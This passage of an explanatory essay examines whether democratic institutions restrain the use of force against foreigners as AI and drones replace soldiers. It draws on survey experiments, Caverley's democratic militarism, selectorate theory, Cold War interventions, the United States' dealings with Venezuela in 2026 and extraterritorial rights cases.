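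Experiments avoid part of this problem because they compare people within the same country, who presumably use the scale in similar ways. Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and colleagues ran an experiment on autonomous weapons in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what respondents read about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk had similar effects in all four countries, and the type of enemy made no significant difference. Overall support was highest in China.

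The two studies are therefore some evidence that Chinese people accept military AI more readily than people in most democracies do, but little evidence that China's form of government is the cause. If anything, the similar response to targeting errors suggests that concern about them doesn't depend on living in a democracy. Neither study measured how many foreign civilians people would be willing to kill. There is plenty of evidence on that question about democracies, but almost none about autocracies.

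### Whether officials follow opinion

A democracy could still differ from an autocracy in how much its leaders listen to the public. In an experiment described in Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025), British members of parliament and American and British government employees read about possible nuclear strikes with different levels of public support.

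In a scenario where Iran had used chemical weapons, officials and parliamentarians were significantly more willing to use nuclear weapons first when they read that the public was in favour. They were also more likely to think their country would do so. In another scenario, where North Korea had already carried out a nuclear strike, public support for retaliation influenced British government employees but had no significant effect on American ones or on members of parliament.

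Public opinion can therefore influence the people who make or carry out policy, at least when they have a real choice about whether to escalate, but it can push them toward attacking or away from it. An autocrat who ignores the public is subject to neither pressure. The experiment included no officials from autocracies, so it can't show how much less responsive they are to public opinion.

Leaders can also gain support for a strike by ordering it. Only 47.7 percent of Sagan and Valentino's respondents preferred the strike that would kill 2 million people, but about 59 percent said they would approve if the president ordered it. More than one in ten would apparently back a decision they wouldn't have made themselves. This is partly why Sagan and Valentino doubt that public opinion would seriously constrain a president in wartime.

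### From survey answers to real wars

People answering a survey know that nobody will die. Sagan and Valentino think this makes their experiment a conservative test of support for killing civilians, because it can't reproduce the urgency and anger of a real war. Carpenter and Montgomery conclude instead that a majority would probably oppose deliberate attacks on civilians in real life, where the choice would be less artificial and people would hear about the law.

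Polls about Hiroshima give Sagan and Valentino some support. In August 1945, 85 percent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings, compared with 46 percent in 2015. In a poll that November, 22.7 percent said that the United States should have quickly dropped many more atomic bombs before Japan had a chance to surrender. The war had made Americans far more willing to kill civilians than their descendants were in 2015. But the bomb was secret, so nobody could poll Americans about using it beforehand, and by the time of these polls they knew that Japan had surrendered. The polls are evidence that voters didn't punish the decision, but they don't show that voters would have chosen it in advance.

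The exact percentages in these experiments are poor forecasts because they change with the wording, the list of options and who started the war. The more dependable result is that voters become more willing to kill foreign civilians as more of their own soldiers are at risk, and are much less sensitive to how many civilians would die. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan fit this pattern. According to The National Interest, American opposition to them was largely a response to American deaths, although far more Iraqis and Afghans died.

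## Democratic incentives that make force easier to use

Elected leaders who fear voters' anger over dead soldiers can stay out of a war or fight it in a way that keeps their own soldiers alive. Better weapons make the second option easier, and it doesn't require sparing anyone on the other side. Elections also give leaders some reasons to fight that have little to do with the losses a war would bring.

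### When someone else pays for the war

Kant expected citizens to refuse wars because they would have to fight in them and pay for them. Jonathan Caverley, in *Democratic Militarism* (2014), considers what happens when the citizens who decide elections do very little of either. His theory is about the *median voter*, the person in the middle when voters are ranked by income. A party that wins over this voter usually wins a majority. The median voter earns less than the average income, because a few very rich people pull the average up, and so pays less than the average tax where taxes rise with income. If the army also replaces soldiers with machines, the median voter faces little danger and a small bill. This creates what economists call moral hazard, where people take bigger risks because someone else will bear the losses. In Holland's interview *Does Rising Inequality Make a Democracy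 More Warlike?* (2014), Caverley describes such a war as "an exercise in check-writing rather than social mobilization".

In an invented example, a war is worth 100 to every citizen, in whatever units they use to compare safety, money and lives. Every citizen also bears an equal loss from casualties. The median voter pays half the average tax in every row except the third.

| Army and taxes | Casualties | Median voter's tax | Median voter's total cost | Average citizen's total cost | Does the median voter agree? |
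|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly soldiers, rich pay more | 80 | 40 | 120 | 160 | No |
| Mostly machines, rich pay more | 10 | 50 | 60 | 110 | Yes |
| Mostly machines, everyone pays the same | 10 | 100 | 110 | 110 | No |
| Much cheaper machines, rich pay more | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | Yes |

In the second row, the median voter agrees to a war that costs the country more than it gains. This result requires both the machines and the uneven taxes. The table doesn't count foreign deaths, so its costs would be the same whether the war killed a hundred foreigners or a million. Voters who minded those deaths would value the war at less than 100, but the experiments on killing civilians suggest that for many the reduction would be small.

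Caverley is concerned with democracies that fight wars that aren't worth the money. The war in the last row is well worth the money, at least to the country that starts it, so even a perfectly equal tax would give voters no reason to refuse. A dominant power with an AI-run army would probably be closer to this case, so fixing the moral hazard at home wouldn't protect outsiders much.

Wars have often left most voters personally unaffected. Caverley cites a 1967 poll in which only 44 percent of Americans said the Vietnam War had affected their personal lives, and those people mentioned inflation more often than casualties. France sent conscripts to Algeria in the 1950s, but it exempted much of the middle class and relied heavily on Algerian recruits to control the countryside. In September 1957, 51 percent of French respondents called the war the most important problem for France, but only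 9 percent said the same for their own family.

Democracies took part in less than 15 percent of new international military interventions from 1960 to 1989, but in 43 percent of new conflicts from 2000 to 2009. This fits Caverley's theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that by the 2000s there were many more democracies and no Soviet Union to oppose them.

The part about taxes is doubtful. In Lake, Coyne and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 12* (2016), a set of reviews of Caverley's book, David Lake points out that studies of other government spending give little support to the idea that median voters make the rich pay. Sales and payroll taxes offset progressive income taxes, and rich people have influence beyond their votes. But the example holds even if the rich don't pay much more than everyone else, because the median voter agrees to the second war as long as their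 own tax is below 90, when the average is 100. Governments can also borrow, as the United States largely did for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which leaves much of the bill to future taxpayers.

Another reviewer, Elizabeth Saunders, compares a strong and a weak version of the theory. In the strong version, voters who pay little push their leaders toward war. In the weak version, they stop watching their leaders and let them do as they like. Saunders finds the weak version more plausible, because most voters don't follow foreign policy closely and tend to defer to politicians. Caverley expects the weak version to make democracies less predictable, but not necessarily more warlike. Outsiders' safety would then depend mostly on who was in office, much as it does with an autocracy.

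Caverley thinks a median voter who can shift the burdens of war onto others may be as aggressive as any despot, or more so. Lake expects autocracies to remain more aggressive, because their rulers can also shift those burdens by taxing the poor or forcing them to fight. Russia, for example, has recruited prisoners for its war in Ukraine. If Lake is right, replacing soldiers with machines would make less difference to an autocrat, who could already ignore many of the casualties. Democracies would lose some of their advantage but would not necessarily become more dangerous than autocracies.

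### What drones do to support for war

Studies of drones can test whether people favour war more when none of their own soldiers are at risk. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke (2018) told Americans that al-Qaeda had set up bases in Yemen and that the United States planned to attack them. Each person read that the attack would use drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers. In a representative sample of 1,000 adults, the odds of giving the attack the strongest possible support were 28 percent lower for paratroopers than for drones. Support was not significantly higher for drones than for crewed aircraft, probably because Americans already thought bombing was safe for the pilots.

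Even the gap in support between drones and paratroopers may have little to do with troop safety. A government might choose drones because the target is especially dangerous for ground troops, so people who read about drones may imagine a different conflict from people who read about paratroopers. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, removed this clue by saying that the weather had determined the choice. Across three experiments, support no longer differed between drones and ground troops. Shelby, in *Prone to Drone*, however, found that people saw drones as less risky and supported force more as a result. But Walsh also worked on the original study of drones and paratroopers, and the 2020 design directly addresses a weakness in it, so the effect on voters is probably small.

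The effect of robotic weapons on public support for military intervention may be no larger in autocracies than in democracies. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a RAND dissertation submitted in 2023, found that robotic weapons made no significant difference to Russians' support for a military intervention.

Walsh and Schulzke also found that people consistently preferred a non-violent option when the scenario offered one. So there is little sign that voters demand more wars because drones are available. The American campaign in Pakistan looks more like the weak version of Caverley's theory. The United States launched four drone strikes there in 2007 and about 120 in 2010. In between, Barack Obama won an election after promising to bring troops home from Iraq. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism estimated that drones killed 2,476 to 3,989 people in Pakistan from 2004 onward, and that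 11 to 39 percent of the casualties were civilians.

In 2012 the American government tightened its rules to protect civilians, and the number of strikes fell to 48. According to Walsh and Schulzke, officials tightened the rules as parties and other groups in Pakistan increasingly criticised the deaths. This criticism mattered because the United States wanted the Pakistani government's cooperation, but a dominant power would need such cooperation less.

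Drones may affect leaders more than voters. Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2018) argues that drones make leaders use force more often but also help stop crises from escalating. Lin-Greenberg tested this in war games with senior military officers. No team proposed a retaliatory strike after an opponent shot down a drone, but every team retaliated for the loss of a crewed aircraft, according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*. Similarly, after Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, Donald Trump called off a strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

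Weapons that are more autonomous might also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. The United States reportedly used AI to select targets in its 2026 air strikes on Iran, and Jungherr and colleagues note reports that this allowed it to hit an unprecedented number in a short time. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer 2025) found in experiments that Americans blamed the drone operator less for civilian deaths when the drone was more autonomous. Leaders would have more reason to be careful if Americans transferred that blame to the president, but less if they decided that nobody was to blame.

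### Protecting soldiers at civilians' expense

Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco found in *Bear Any Burden?* (2010) that democracies lose fewer of their own soldiers and civilians in wars than other states do. They attributed much of the difference to the fact that democracies tend to bring superior forces and strong allies, fight far from home and choose strategies that keep their losses down.

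Some of these methods move the danger onto foreigners. In the 1999 war over Kosovo, NATO pilots spent much of the campaign above 15,000 feet to avoid Serbian air defences, which made some targets harder to identify. NATO lost nobody in combat, while Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilian deaths from the bombing. Flying lower might have saved some of those civilians, though the number is unknowable.

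*Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (Downes 2006) examines the more extreme case of states that target civilians on purpose. It analyses wars between states from 1816 to 2003 and identifies two main causes. In long wars of attrition, governments become desperate to win and to save their own soldiers, so they attack civilians to make the enemy give up. States that want to annex territory attack civilians to remove people who might resist or rebel. Downes's example of desperation is Britain's blockade of Germany in the First World War, when an elected government tried to starve its enemy into submission.

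Downes (2007), in *Restraint or Propellant?*, looked at wars from 1900 to 2003 and found democracies significantly more likely than other states to kill over 50,000 civilians. In wars of attrition, they killed about as many civilians as autocracies, or perhaps more. They did not appear to kill fewer in more recent wars. One possible reason for these death tolls is that elected leaders are under more pressure than autocrats to end a costly war.

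However, the 50,000 threshold puts a state that killed 60,000 civilians in the same group as one that killed ten million, and the worst killers of foreign civilians in that period included Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan. Only a few wars pass the threshold, so the result probably depends heavily on what Britain and the United States did in a handful of them. The finding is strong evidence that democracy doesn't prevent mass killing of civilians in a desperate war, but weaker evidence that democracies are worse than autocracies.

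A dominant power would rarely be desperate. Downes argues in *Targeting Civilians in War* that democracies were able to win the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 invasion of Iraq without intentionally targeting civilians because they quickly defeated weak opponents. Walsh and Schulzke also found that people were more willing to compensate the families of dead civilians after a drone strike than after an equally precise strike by a crewed aircraft with the same civilian casualties. People apparently had more concern for the other side when their own side faced no danger.

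As a democracy becomes stronger, the danger it poses to outsiders may therefore change. Its leaders would have less reason to burn cities to end a war, but also less reason to avoid starting one. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many wars they would start and on what follows, since an occupied population can turn a quick victory into a long struggle.

### Exaggerated threats and popular wars

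Voters learn about foreign threats mainly from better-informed people, some of whom gain from exaggerating the threats. Christopher Coyne, another of Caverley's reviewers, argues that agencies, consultants and contractors can exaggerate dangers to protect their budgets, and that official secrecy makes this hard to detect. Elected leaders also have a reason to exaggerate, because democracies need more public support for a war than dictatorships do. John Schuessler's *Deceit on the Road to War* (2015) makes a related argument about how American presidents misled the public.

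Before invading Iraq in 2003, the Bush administration told Americans that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. George W. Bush's approval rating in Gallup polls rose from 58 to 71 percent as the war began. In October 2004, the government's own inspectors reported that Iraq had no stockpiles of these weapons. Voters re-elected Bush a month later. Autocrats exaggerate threats too, and few people at home can safely contradict them. Democracies are better at exposing false claims, but usually after those claims have helped leaders win support for war.

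A rise in approval like Bush's is called a rally effect, and it could tempt leaders to start a fight to distract voters from problems at home. *The Dividends of Diversion* (2009) examined military interventions by 140 countries between 1950 and 1996 and found that mature democracies, as a group, were more prone than non-democracies to use force in this way and gained more from it. Other researchers have found the reverse, or no difference. Autocracies also do it sometimes. The usual example is Argentina's military government, which was in serious trouble at home when it invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982.

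The political reward for using force is often small, and one study of American presidents found that it often came to less than a percentage point. Matthew Baum found that presidents try to produce a rally only when they are confident the operation will succeed. This must have deterred some of them, but the leader of a dominant power could be confident of success nearly every time.

### Threats that leaders can't take back

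The audience costs that make a leader's threats believable can also push the leader into war when a threat fails. Suppose a leader would lose 10 points of popularity by quietly dropping a demand and 30 by going to war. The leader drops the demand. If the leader has threatened war on television, so that backing down would now lose 40 points, war becomes the better choice. If machines reduced the loss from war to 5 points, the leader would prefer war to dropping the demand even without having threatened it.

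Leaders usually avoid being forced into war by their own threats. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders tend to keep their threats vague, and that voters care more about the policy itself than about whether it matches an earlier threat. In 2012 Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a "red line". After the Syrian government killed hundreds of people with sarin the next year, Obama asked Congress for permission to strike, then accepted a deal to remove the weapons. He was criticized, but his threat didn't force him into a war.

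This mechanism also doesn't distinguish democracies from autocracies very well, since single-party regimes seem to face audience costs too. It is probably the weakest of the democratic pressures toward force, and a dominant power would need it least.

### Wars to spread freedom

Liberal values can be a reason to attack. Michael Doyle argued in the 1980s that liberal states trust one another because each government rests on its citizens' consent. They distrust governments without that consent, which they see as already at war with their own people. The same belief in consent can therefore make a liberal state unwilling to compromise with a dictatorship and eager to intervene. Michael Desch went further in *America's Liberal Illiberalism* (2007), arguing that liberalism leads Americans to see states unlike their own as threats and to try to remake them.

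Amodei's wish to weaken autocracies from the inside is close to what Doyle and Desch describe. The survey finding that Americans are more willing to attack a country that tortures its citizens also fits their argument. But voters don't seem keen on wars fought for liberal ideals. Walsh and Schulzke compared four purposes for a military operation, and respondents supported fighting terrorism most and humanitarian intervention least, with changing another country's internal politics third. A leader who wants to spread democracy would win more support by citing a security threat, as Bush did in 2003.

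Autocracies have also had crusades. The Soviet Union, for example, used force to install and protect communist governments. Liberal crusades can help some outsiders, since people living under a murderous government may want a foreign army to remove it. But those people don't get to decide whether the army comes. A dominant power could act on its own idea of what is good for them, and rivals would no longer make it hesitate.

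### Choosing wars carefully and giving them up

*Democracies at War* (2002), by Dan Reiter and Allan Stam, argues instead that elected leaders choose their wars carefully because voters punish defeat. By their count, democracies win as many as 93 percent of the wars they start. Caverley uses data less favourable to this claim, in which democracies won 62 percent of their wars against other states between 1816 and 1990, compared with 40 percent for non-democracies. Such caution has probably spared some countries an invasion, but a dominant power would see little risk in attacking anyone. Downes also tested whether careful choice leads to short, easy wars with few civilian deaths, and the data did not support it.

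Gil Merom argued in *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003) that democracies often lose to much weaker opponents because their own citizens won't tolerate the brutality needed to win. Educated middle-class people object to the casualties and to the army's conduct, and the government eventually must choose between restraining its army and losing public support. In one of Merom's main examples, France lost in Algeria even though its army had the upper hand in the fighting. Reports of torture had helped turn many French people against the war. Citizens' objections protect outsiders much better than a government's fear of losing does, because they can restrain a democracy even when it is winning.

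It is less clear how often Merom's protection works. Jason Lyall found in 2010 that democracy had little independent effect on whether states defeated insurgencies, once he accounted for differences such as how heavily their armies relied on machines. Autocracies also give up on such wars, as the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan in 1989. The protection is slow, too. France left Algeria in 1962, after nearly eight years of fighting and several hundred thousand Algerian deaths. The citizens who turned against the war needed those years to learn what their army was doing and to organise against it, and many of them learned about the army's conduct from soldiers who had been there. With an army of machines, no soldiers would come home to report what they had seen, and the war might be over before anyone had time to object.

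## Why elected leaders may prefer obedient autocrats abroad

After a quick victory, a dominant power may get to choose who governs the defeated country. *Selectorate theory* predicts that elected leaders will often get more of what they want from a foreign dictator than from a foreign democracy. This is a reason to doubt that a democratic power would choose whoever the local people would elect.

### How leaders keep their supporters

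Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out the theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that leaders want above all to stay in office. The *selectorate* is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the *winning coalition* is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the coalition may be nearly half of it. A dictatorship that rigs its elections may have a selectorate of millions but a coalition of a few hundred generals, officials and relatives.

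Leaders can reward supporters with private goods, such as cash and contracts, which only those supporters receive. They can also provide public goods, such as clean water and national security, which benefit everyone. Suppose a leader has $1 billion, enough to build a water system worth $500 to each citizen. A dictator with a coalition of 1,000 supporters could instead give each of them $1 million, which they would much prefer. A leader who needs five million supporters could give them only $200 each. Those supporters would rather have the water, so even a leader no kinder than the dictator has a reason to build it.

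The size of the selectorate relative to the coalition affects loyalty, because a rival may not need the supporters who desert to him. If the rival picks a coalition at random from a selectorate of ten million, a deserter has a 1 in 10,000 chance of joining a coalition of 1,000 and a 1 in 2 chance of joining a coalition of five million. A dictator's supporters therefore have much more to lose by deserting, and they may stay loyal through a famine or a lost war as long as the payments continue.

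An elected leader has to deliver policies that millions of people want, and some of those policies depend on foreign governments. Voters may want cheap fuel, fewer migrants or protection from terrorists based abroad. In this theory, the pressure to serve their own citizens also makes leaders seek concessions from other countries.

### The price of a concession

Suppose an elected leader wants a poor country of ten million adults to sell its oil cheaply, which would leave each of those adults one unit worse off. The country's own leader will agree only in return for a payment that covers the loss to the people who keep that leader in office.

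| Form of government | Supporters to compensate | Price of the concession | People who lose and get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Democracy | 5 million | 5 million | 5 million |

If the oil deal is worth two million units to the buyer, the buyer makes a profit of 1,999,000 by dealing with the autocrat and a loss by dealing with the democratic leader. The buyer would therefore gain from spending up to 1,999,000 units to stop the country becoming a democracy. The autocrat's price is low because nobody has to compensate most of the people who lose from the deal.

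The example overstates what it usually costs to buy a concession from an elected government. A buyer could pay a democracy with a public good, such as a port, that costs less than five million units and is worth at least one unit to each supporter. Some concessions are also popular. A country that fears its neighbour may want a foreign military base, and its elected government might then accept one without payment.

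A dominant power could use threats instead of payments, but an autocracy would probably still be easier to deal with. Frightening the few people who control its army and treasury is simpler than frightening five million voters and the leaders they elect next.

Amodei's proposal to share AI's benefits with countries that support the democratic coalition is an exchange of this kind, but AI might make democracies cheaper partners. An AI medical service may be expensive to develop but cheap to offer to one more patient, so giving five million people a benefit worth one unit each could cost far less than five million units. A dictator's supporters might still prefer money, weapons or surveillance tools.

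### Aid as payment

In *A Political Economy of Aid* (2009), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith applied this argument to aid from rich countries between 1960 and 2001. They found little sign that humanitarian motives explained who received it. Governments with small coalitions were more likely to get aid, but among recipients, those with larger coalitions got more, as the theory predicts if it takes more aid to win concessions from them.

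Need could explain part of this, since poor countries are more often autocracies. The United Nations Security Council allows a better test, because ten of its members hold temporary seats and a country's vote matters more to the great powers while it holds one. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rose by 59 percent while it was on the council, although its people were presumably no needier than before.

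In *The Pernicious Consequences of UN Security Council Membership* (2010), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that temporary members became less democratic and restricted the press more than similar countries that weren't elected. Their economies also shrank by 3.5 percent relative to those of other countries over the two years of membership and the two that followed. The damage was greatest in autocracies. Other governments elect these members, so the comparison isn't a true experiment, but it suggests that paying a dictator for cooperation can hurt the dictator's subjects even when nobody intends it.

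### Democracy after interventions

Powerful states have often gone further and chosen or protected foreign leaders. *Persistent Failure?* (Malis, Querubin and Satyanath, 2020), a review of research on interventions since the Second World War, cites an estimate that the CIA had installed or propped up the government in 20 percent of country-years (each country counted once per year) during the Cold War, and the KGB in 10 percent.

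In *Intervention and Democracy* (2006), Bueno de Mesquita and George Downs combined data on disputes between states, foreign involvement in civil wars and UN peacekeeping to test how military interventions affected democracy in the target countries. They found "little if any improvement, and all too often erosion". In their explanation, elected interveners want policy concessions for their citizens and autocratic interveners want resources for their insiders, and both find an autocrat easier to deal with.

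That study covered open uses of force. In *Superpower Interventions and Their Consequences for Democracy* (2008), Easterly, Satyanath and Berger added secret operations and compared a democratic superpower with an autocratic one. They used declassified documents and histories of the Cold War to identify when the United States or the Soviet Union installed a leader or kept one in office. Of the 127 countries in their main analysis, the CIA had helped install leaders in 24, and the KGB or its predecessor in 16.

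They divided the Cold War into five-year periods and asked whether an intervention in one period was followed by less democracy in the next. A country counted as democratic only if an election had led to a change of government, so a dictator's rigged elections didn't count. They controlled for the country's earlier level of democracy, its income, its economic growth and its continent.

A superpower might also intervene in countries where democracy was already about to fail. To address this, the researchers used geography to predict interventions. The United States was less likely to intervene near Moscow, where the Soviet Union would resist, and the Soviet Union was less likely to intervene in the Americas or in Europe west of Germany. By this method, American interventions reduced democracy by 36 percent and Soviet ones by 33 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

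The method works only if geography affects democracy solely through interventions, after accounting for the researchers' controls. That is doubtful for western Europe, which had other reasons to be democratic, so the Soviet figure could be too high. The American result was also weaker on another common measure, the Polity score, which relies on experts' judgments. Easterly and colleagues distrust that measure here because it comes from the Western side of the Cold War. After American interventions, there were 22 cases in which a country counted as a democracy under Polity but not under their own measure, compared with two after Soviet interventions.

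Later work hasn't settled whether the two superpowers differed. A 2013 study by Easterly, Satyanath and others again found harm from both, though the harm faded with time. Malis and colleagues report that Dov Levin's research on election interference found some evidence that only Soviet and Russian interventions lowered Polity scores, but no such difference in how often democracies collapsed.

Two superpowers are a very small sample, and similar effects on foreign institutions don't make them equally dangerous in other ways. A dictator under American protection might kill many fewer or many more people than one under Soviet protection, and these scores would not show it. But the evidence counts against the assumption that a superpower with free elections will leave other countries with free elections too.

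### Germany and Japan

West Germany and Japan are the obvious counterexamples. The United States helped defeat both countries, occupied them and left them as lasting democracies. In Japan, American officials wrote the first draft of the constitution.

*Forced to Be Free?* (2013), by Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten, examined how typical such successes are, using 70 twentieth-century cases where one state forcibly replaced another's leader. Regime changes imposed by democracies did not, on average, make the targets more democratic. Sponsoring elections or other reforms wasn't enough on its own. Success was likely only where the target already had a developed economy, a fairly homogeneous population and some experience of representative government.

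Germany and Japan had all three. Both were industrial countries, and Germany had been a democracy in the 1920s, when Japan also had elected party governments. After the war, the United States also occupied southern Korea, where incomes were low and Koreans had spent 35 years under Japanese rule. It backed Syngman Rhee there, who became increasingly authoritarian and stayed in power until protests forced him out in 1960.

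Favourable conditions explain why democracy lasted in Germany and Japan, but not why the United States wanted it there. Selectorate theory can partly explain this by the Soviet threat. Many Germans and Japanese wanted American protection, so their elected governments could grant military bases without losing much support. Even so, Japan's prime minister, Nobusuke Kishi, had to resign in 1960 after huge protests over a new security treaty. The CIA also secretly funded Kishi's party, which suggests that American officials didn't entirely trust Japanese voters to choose a friendly government.

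Germany and Japan are still a serious problem for a strong version of the theory. The United States had almost total power over both countries in 1945 and could have ruled them through compliant strongmen. Many American officials believed that democracy would make the two countries less likely to start another war, and some simply thought it was right. Such beliefs can evidently outweigh the fact that a dictator's compliance is easier to secure, at least when officials also expect democracy to make their own country safer.

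A dominant power might have more room to act on such beliefs, because no rival would be competing for its clients. During the Cold War, a dictator who disliked American conditions could turn to Moscow. Thad Dunning found in 2004 that Western aid to sub-Saharan African countries had a small positive effect on democracy after the Cold War but not during it. A study that Malis and colleagues discuss found that European Union aid briefly improved democracy and human rights in recipient countries. So lack of competition may make a democracy a better patron, but it would also remove one of the weaker country's few means of bargaining.

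### Doubts about the theory and the evidence

In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008), Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone challenged the theory's original statistical tests, which were meant to separate the effect of coalition size from the effects of democracy in general. They argued that the method left out relevant influences and so produced biased estimates, and that much of the support for the theory disappeared once they corrected for this. The theory's inventors replied the same year with new tests, in which coalition size still had an effect separate from those of other parts of democracy.

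In *Selectorate Theory, the Democratic Peace, and Public Goods Provision* (2014), Philip Arena and Nicholas Nicoletti disputed that the theory's assumptions lead to its best-known conclusions about war and public goods. The argument about buying concessions needs additional assumptions, for example that supporters dislike the concession and that the leader can keep everyone else quiet. A dictator who gives away too much may face an uprising, and the price of the concession then includes the cost of suppressing it.

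These criticisms weaken the explanation more than they weaken the evidence that democracy fell after interventions. That fall would still need explaining even if coalition size did not matter, and fear of communism might explain most of the American cases without any calculation about prices.

The record is imperfect because interveners choose their targets, and Malis and colleagues warn that researchers can't fully correct for this. But Malis and colleagues doubt that selection is the main reason interventions appear to fail, because studies with more convincing methods, such as those that use accidents in how governments allocated aid or bombing, reach broadly similar conclusions. Satyanath worked on both this review and the study of the two superpowers, so the review isn't an entirely independent check.

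Researchers may also miss some successes. If the prospect of foreign intervention persuades two sides not to fight, there is no war to count. Secret interventions are also hard to count, since historians may learn mostly about those that went spectacularly wrong. Some interventions do help. According to the review, UN missions have a better record than countries acting alone, and interventions aimed at stopping genocide have generally succeeded.

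Researchers may also have judged intervening governments by aims those governments didn't have. A government that wanted a reliable ally and got one would not see the loss of democracy as a failure. Selectorate theory would predict that aim, but the theory is hard to test because governments that want a compliant dictator rarely admit it.

### Venezuela since January 2026

In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to New York to face criminal charges. The opposition had a strong claim to replace him, because its copies of the tally sheets from the 2024 presidential election showed its candidate, Edmundo González, winning by about two to one. González had run because the government barred the opposition's leader, María Corina Machado. But Donald Trump said Machado lacked the support to govern, and chose to work with Maduro's vice-president,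 Delcy Rodríguez, who became acting president. Congress voted on the use of force in Venezuela, but Trump decided which Venezuelan leader to work with.

At first sight, this fits selectorate theory well. Rodríguez depended on a small group of commanders and party officials, who had just seen what could happen to a leader who defied Washington. In September the American energy secretary came to Caracas to sign oil agreements with Chevron and Eni. Standing beside him, Rodríguez said Venezuela would hold elections only when it was "ready", as Guevara reported in *Delcy Rodríguez Comments on Potential Presidential Elections in Venezuela* (2026). Trump agreed that the country wasn't ready yet, according to El Día's *Rodríguez dice que Venezuela votará cuando esté “preparada”* (2026).

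But it isn't clear that Machado would have demanded more in return. She had long promised to open the oil industry to private investors, and many of her supporters welcomed American help. If they wanted the concession anyway, Washington would have little reason under the theory to prefer Rodríguez. A defender of the theory could reply that Venezuelan voters might later change their minds about the oil, and that an elected president would have to listen to them.

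Fear of disorder probably better explains the original choice. The United States had removed Maduro but left his army, police and officials in place. The Wall Street Journal reported that the CIA had judged senior figures from Maduro's government, including Rodríguez, best able to keep the country stable in the short term. Installing Machado against their will might have required an occupation, and Iraq after 2003 had shown the risks of dismantling a state and its army. Analysts quoted in El Comercio's *La hoja de ruta de Estados Unidos para Venezuela* (2026) similarly think a transition requires deals with parts of the old ruling movement.

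American officials give another reason for the delay, saying an immediate vote wouldn't be fair (Euronews, *EE.UU. descarta que Venezuela celebre elecciones por el momento*, 2026). This is plausible, since Maduro's allies controlled the courts and the electoral council. It is also convenient for a government that is getting what it wants from the current leader.

Since August, the United States has supervised talks between the government and part of the opposition. In late October it published a plan under which Venezuela would first reform its courts and electoral authority. Rodríguez would then declare the presidency vacant, leading to an election. The United States wants her to do this in 2027, according to RTVE's *EE.UU. busca que Delcy Rodríguez deje vacante la presidencia en 2027* (2026). Machado, who had recently returned to Venezuela, said she was willing to negotiate. Three days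 after the plan came out, Rodríguez promised elections under a renewed electoral authority but set no date, and she called herself "the right person" to lead the process, as MercoPress reported in *I am the right person* (2026).

Venezuela's electoral agenda was still unsettled when the fourth round of talks began on 13 November, according to Confirmado's *Diálogo en Venezuela* (2026). El Día's *Venezuela renovará el Tribunal Supremo y el Consejo Electoral antes de elecciones* (2026) reports that the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, expects a new Supreme Court in mid-December and a new electoral council after that. The court has 1,066 applicants, including 17 of its current judges, and the UN has warned of bias in the selection, according to Elia's *La ONU alerta de sesgos al renovar el Supremo de Venezuela* (2026).

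The American plan is evidence against the strongest version of selectorate theory, in which Washington would keep Rodríguez. A weaker version, in which Washington is in no hurry to replace a cooperative leader, fits the events so far, but so does a sincere worry about disorder. It would be easier to tell which explanation is right if the date kept slipping after the reforms were complete, or if Venezuelans elected a president who wanted to cancel the oil agreements.

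## Whether legal rights protect foreigners outside the country

Venezuelans had no vote in the United States when Trump chose whom to work with in Venezuela. A legal right could protect foreigners who have no vote, because a judge can enforce it even when the government and most citizens object. *Extraterritorial rights* are constitutional or human rights that bind a state when it acts outside its territory. Courts disagree about who has these rights and have used four tests to decide, often in combination.

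| Test | Whom the state owes rights | Someone it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | Its citizens, wherever they are | A foreigner, even one living in the country |
| Territory | Anyone on its soil | A foreigner just across the border |
| Control over a place | Anyone in an area it runs, such as an occupied city | People in a city it bombs but doesn't occupy |
| Control over a person | Anyone its agents hold | Someone its agents kill from a distance |

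A dominant power that used drones and software would rarely need to occupy a city or arrest anyone, so even the two tests based on control could leave out most of the people it harmed.

### American law

In *Johnson v. Eisentrager* (1950), 21 Germans whom the American army was holding in a prison in Germany asked an American court for *habeas corpus*, an order that makes a jailer justify holding someone. An American military commission in China had convicted them of helping Japan after Germany surrendered. The Supreme Court refused their request because they were enemy foreigners whom the army had captured, tried and imprisoned outside American territory, and because it would have been difficult to bring them to a court.

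*United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990) concerned American agents' warrantless search of a Mexican suspect's homes in Mexico. The Fourth Amendment protects "the people", which Chief Justice William Rehnquist took to mean members of the national community and others with enough of a connection to it. The suspect had been in the United States only a few days, as a prisoner, so the Court ruled that the amendment didn't protect his homes. Justice William Brennan dissented, arguing that if the government expects foreigners abroad to obey its laws, it should obey the Constitution when it investigates them.

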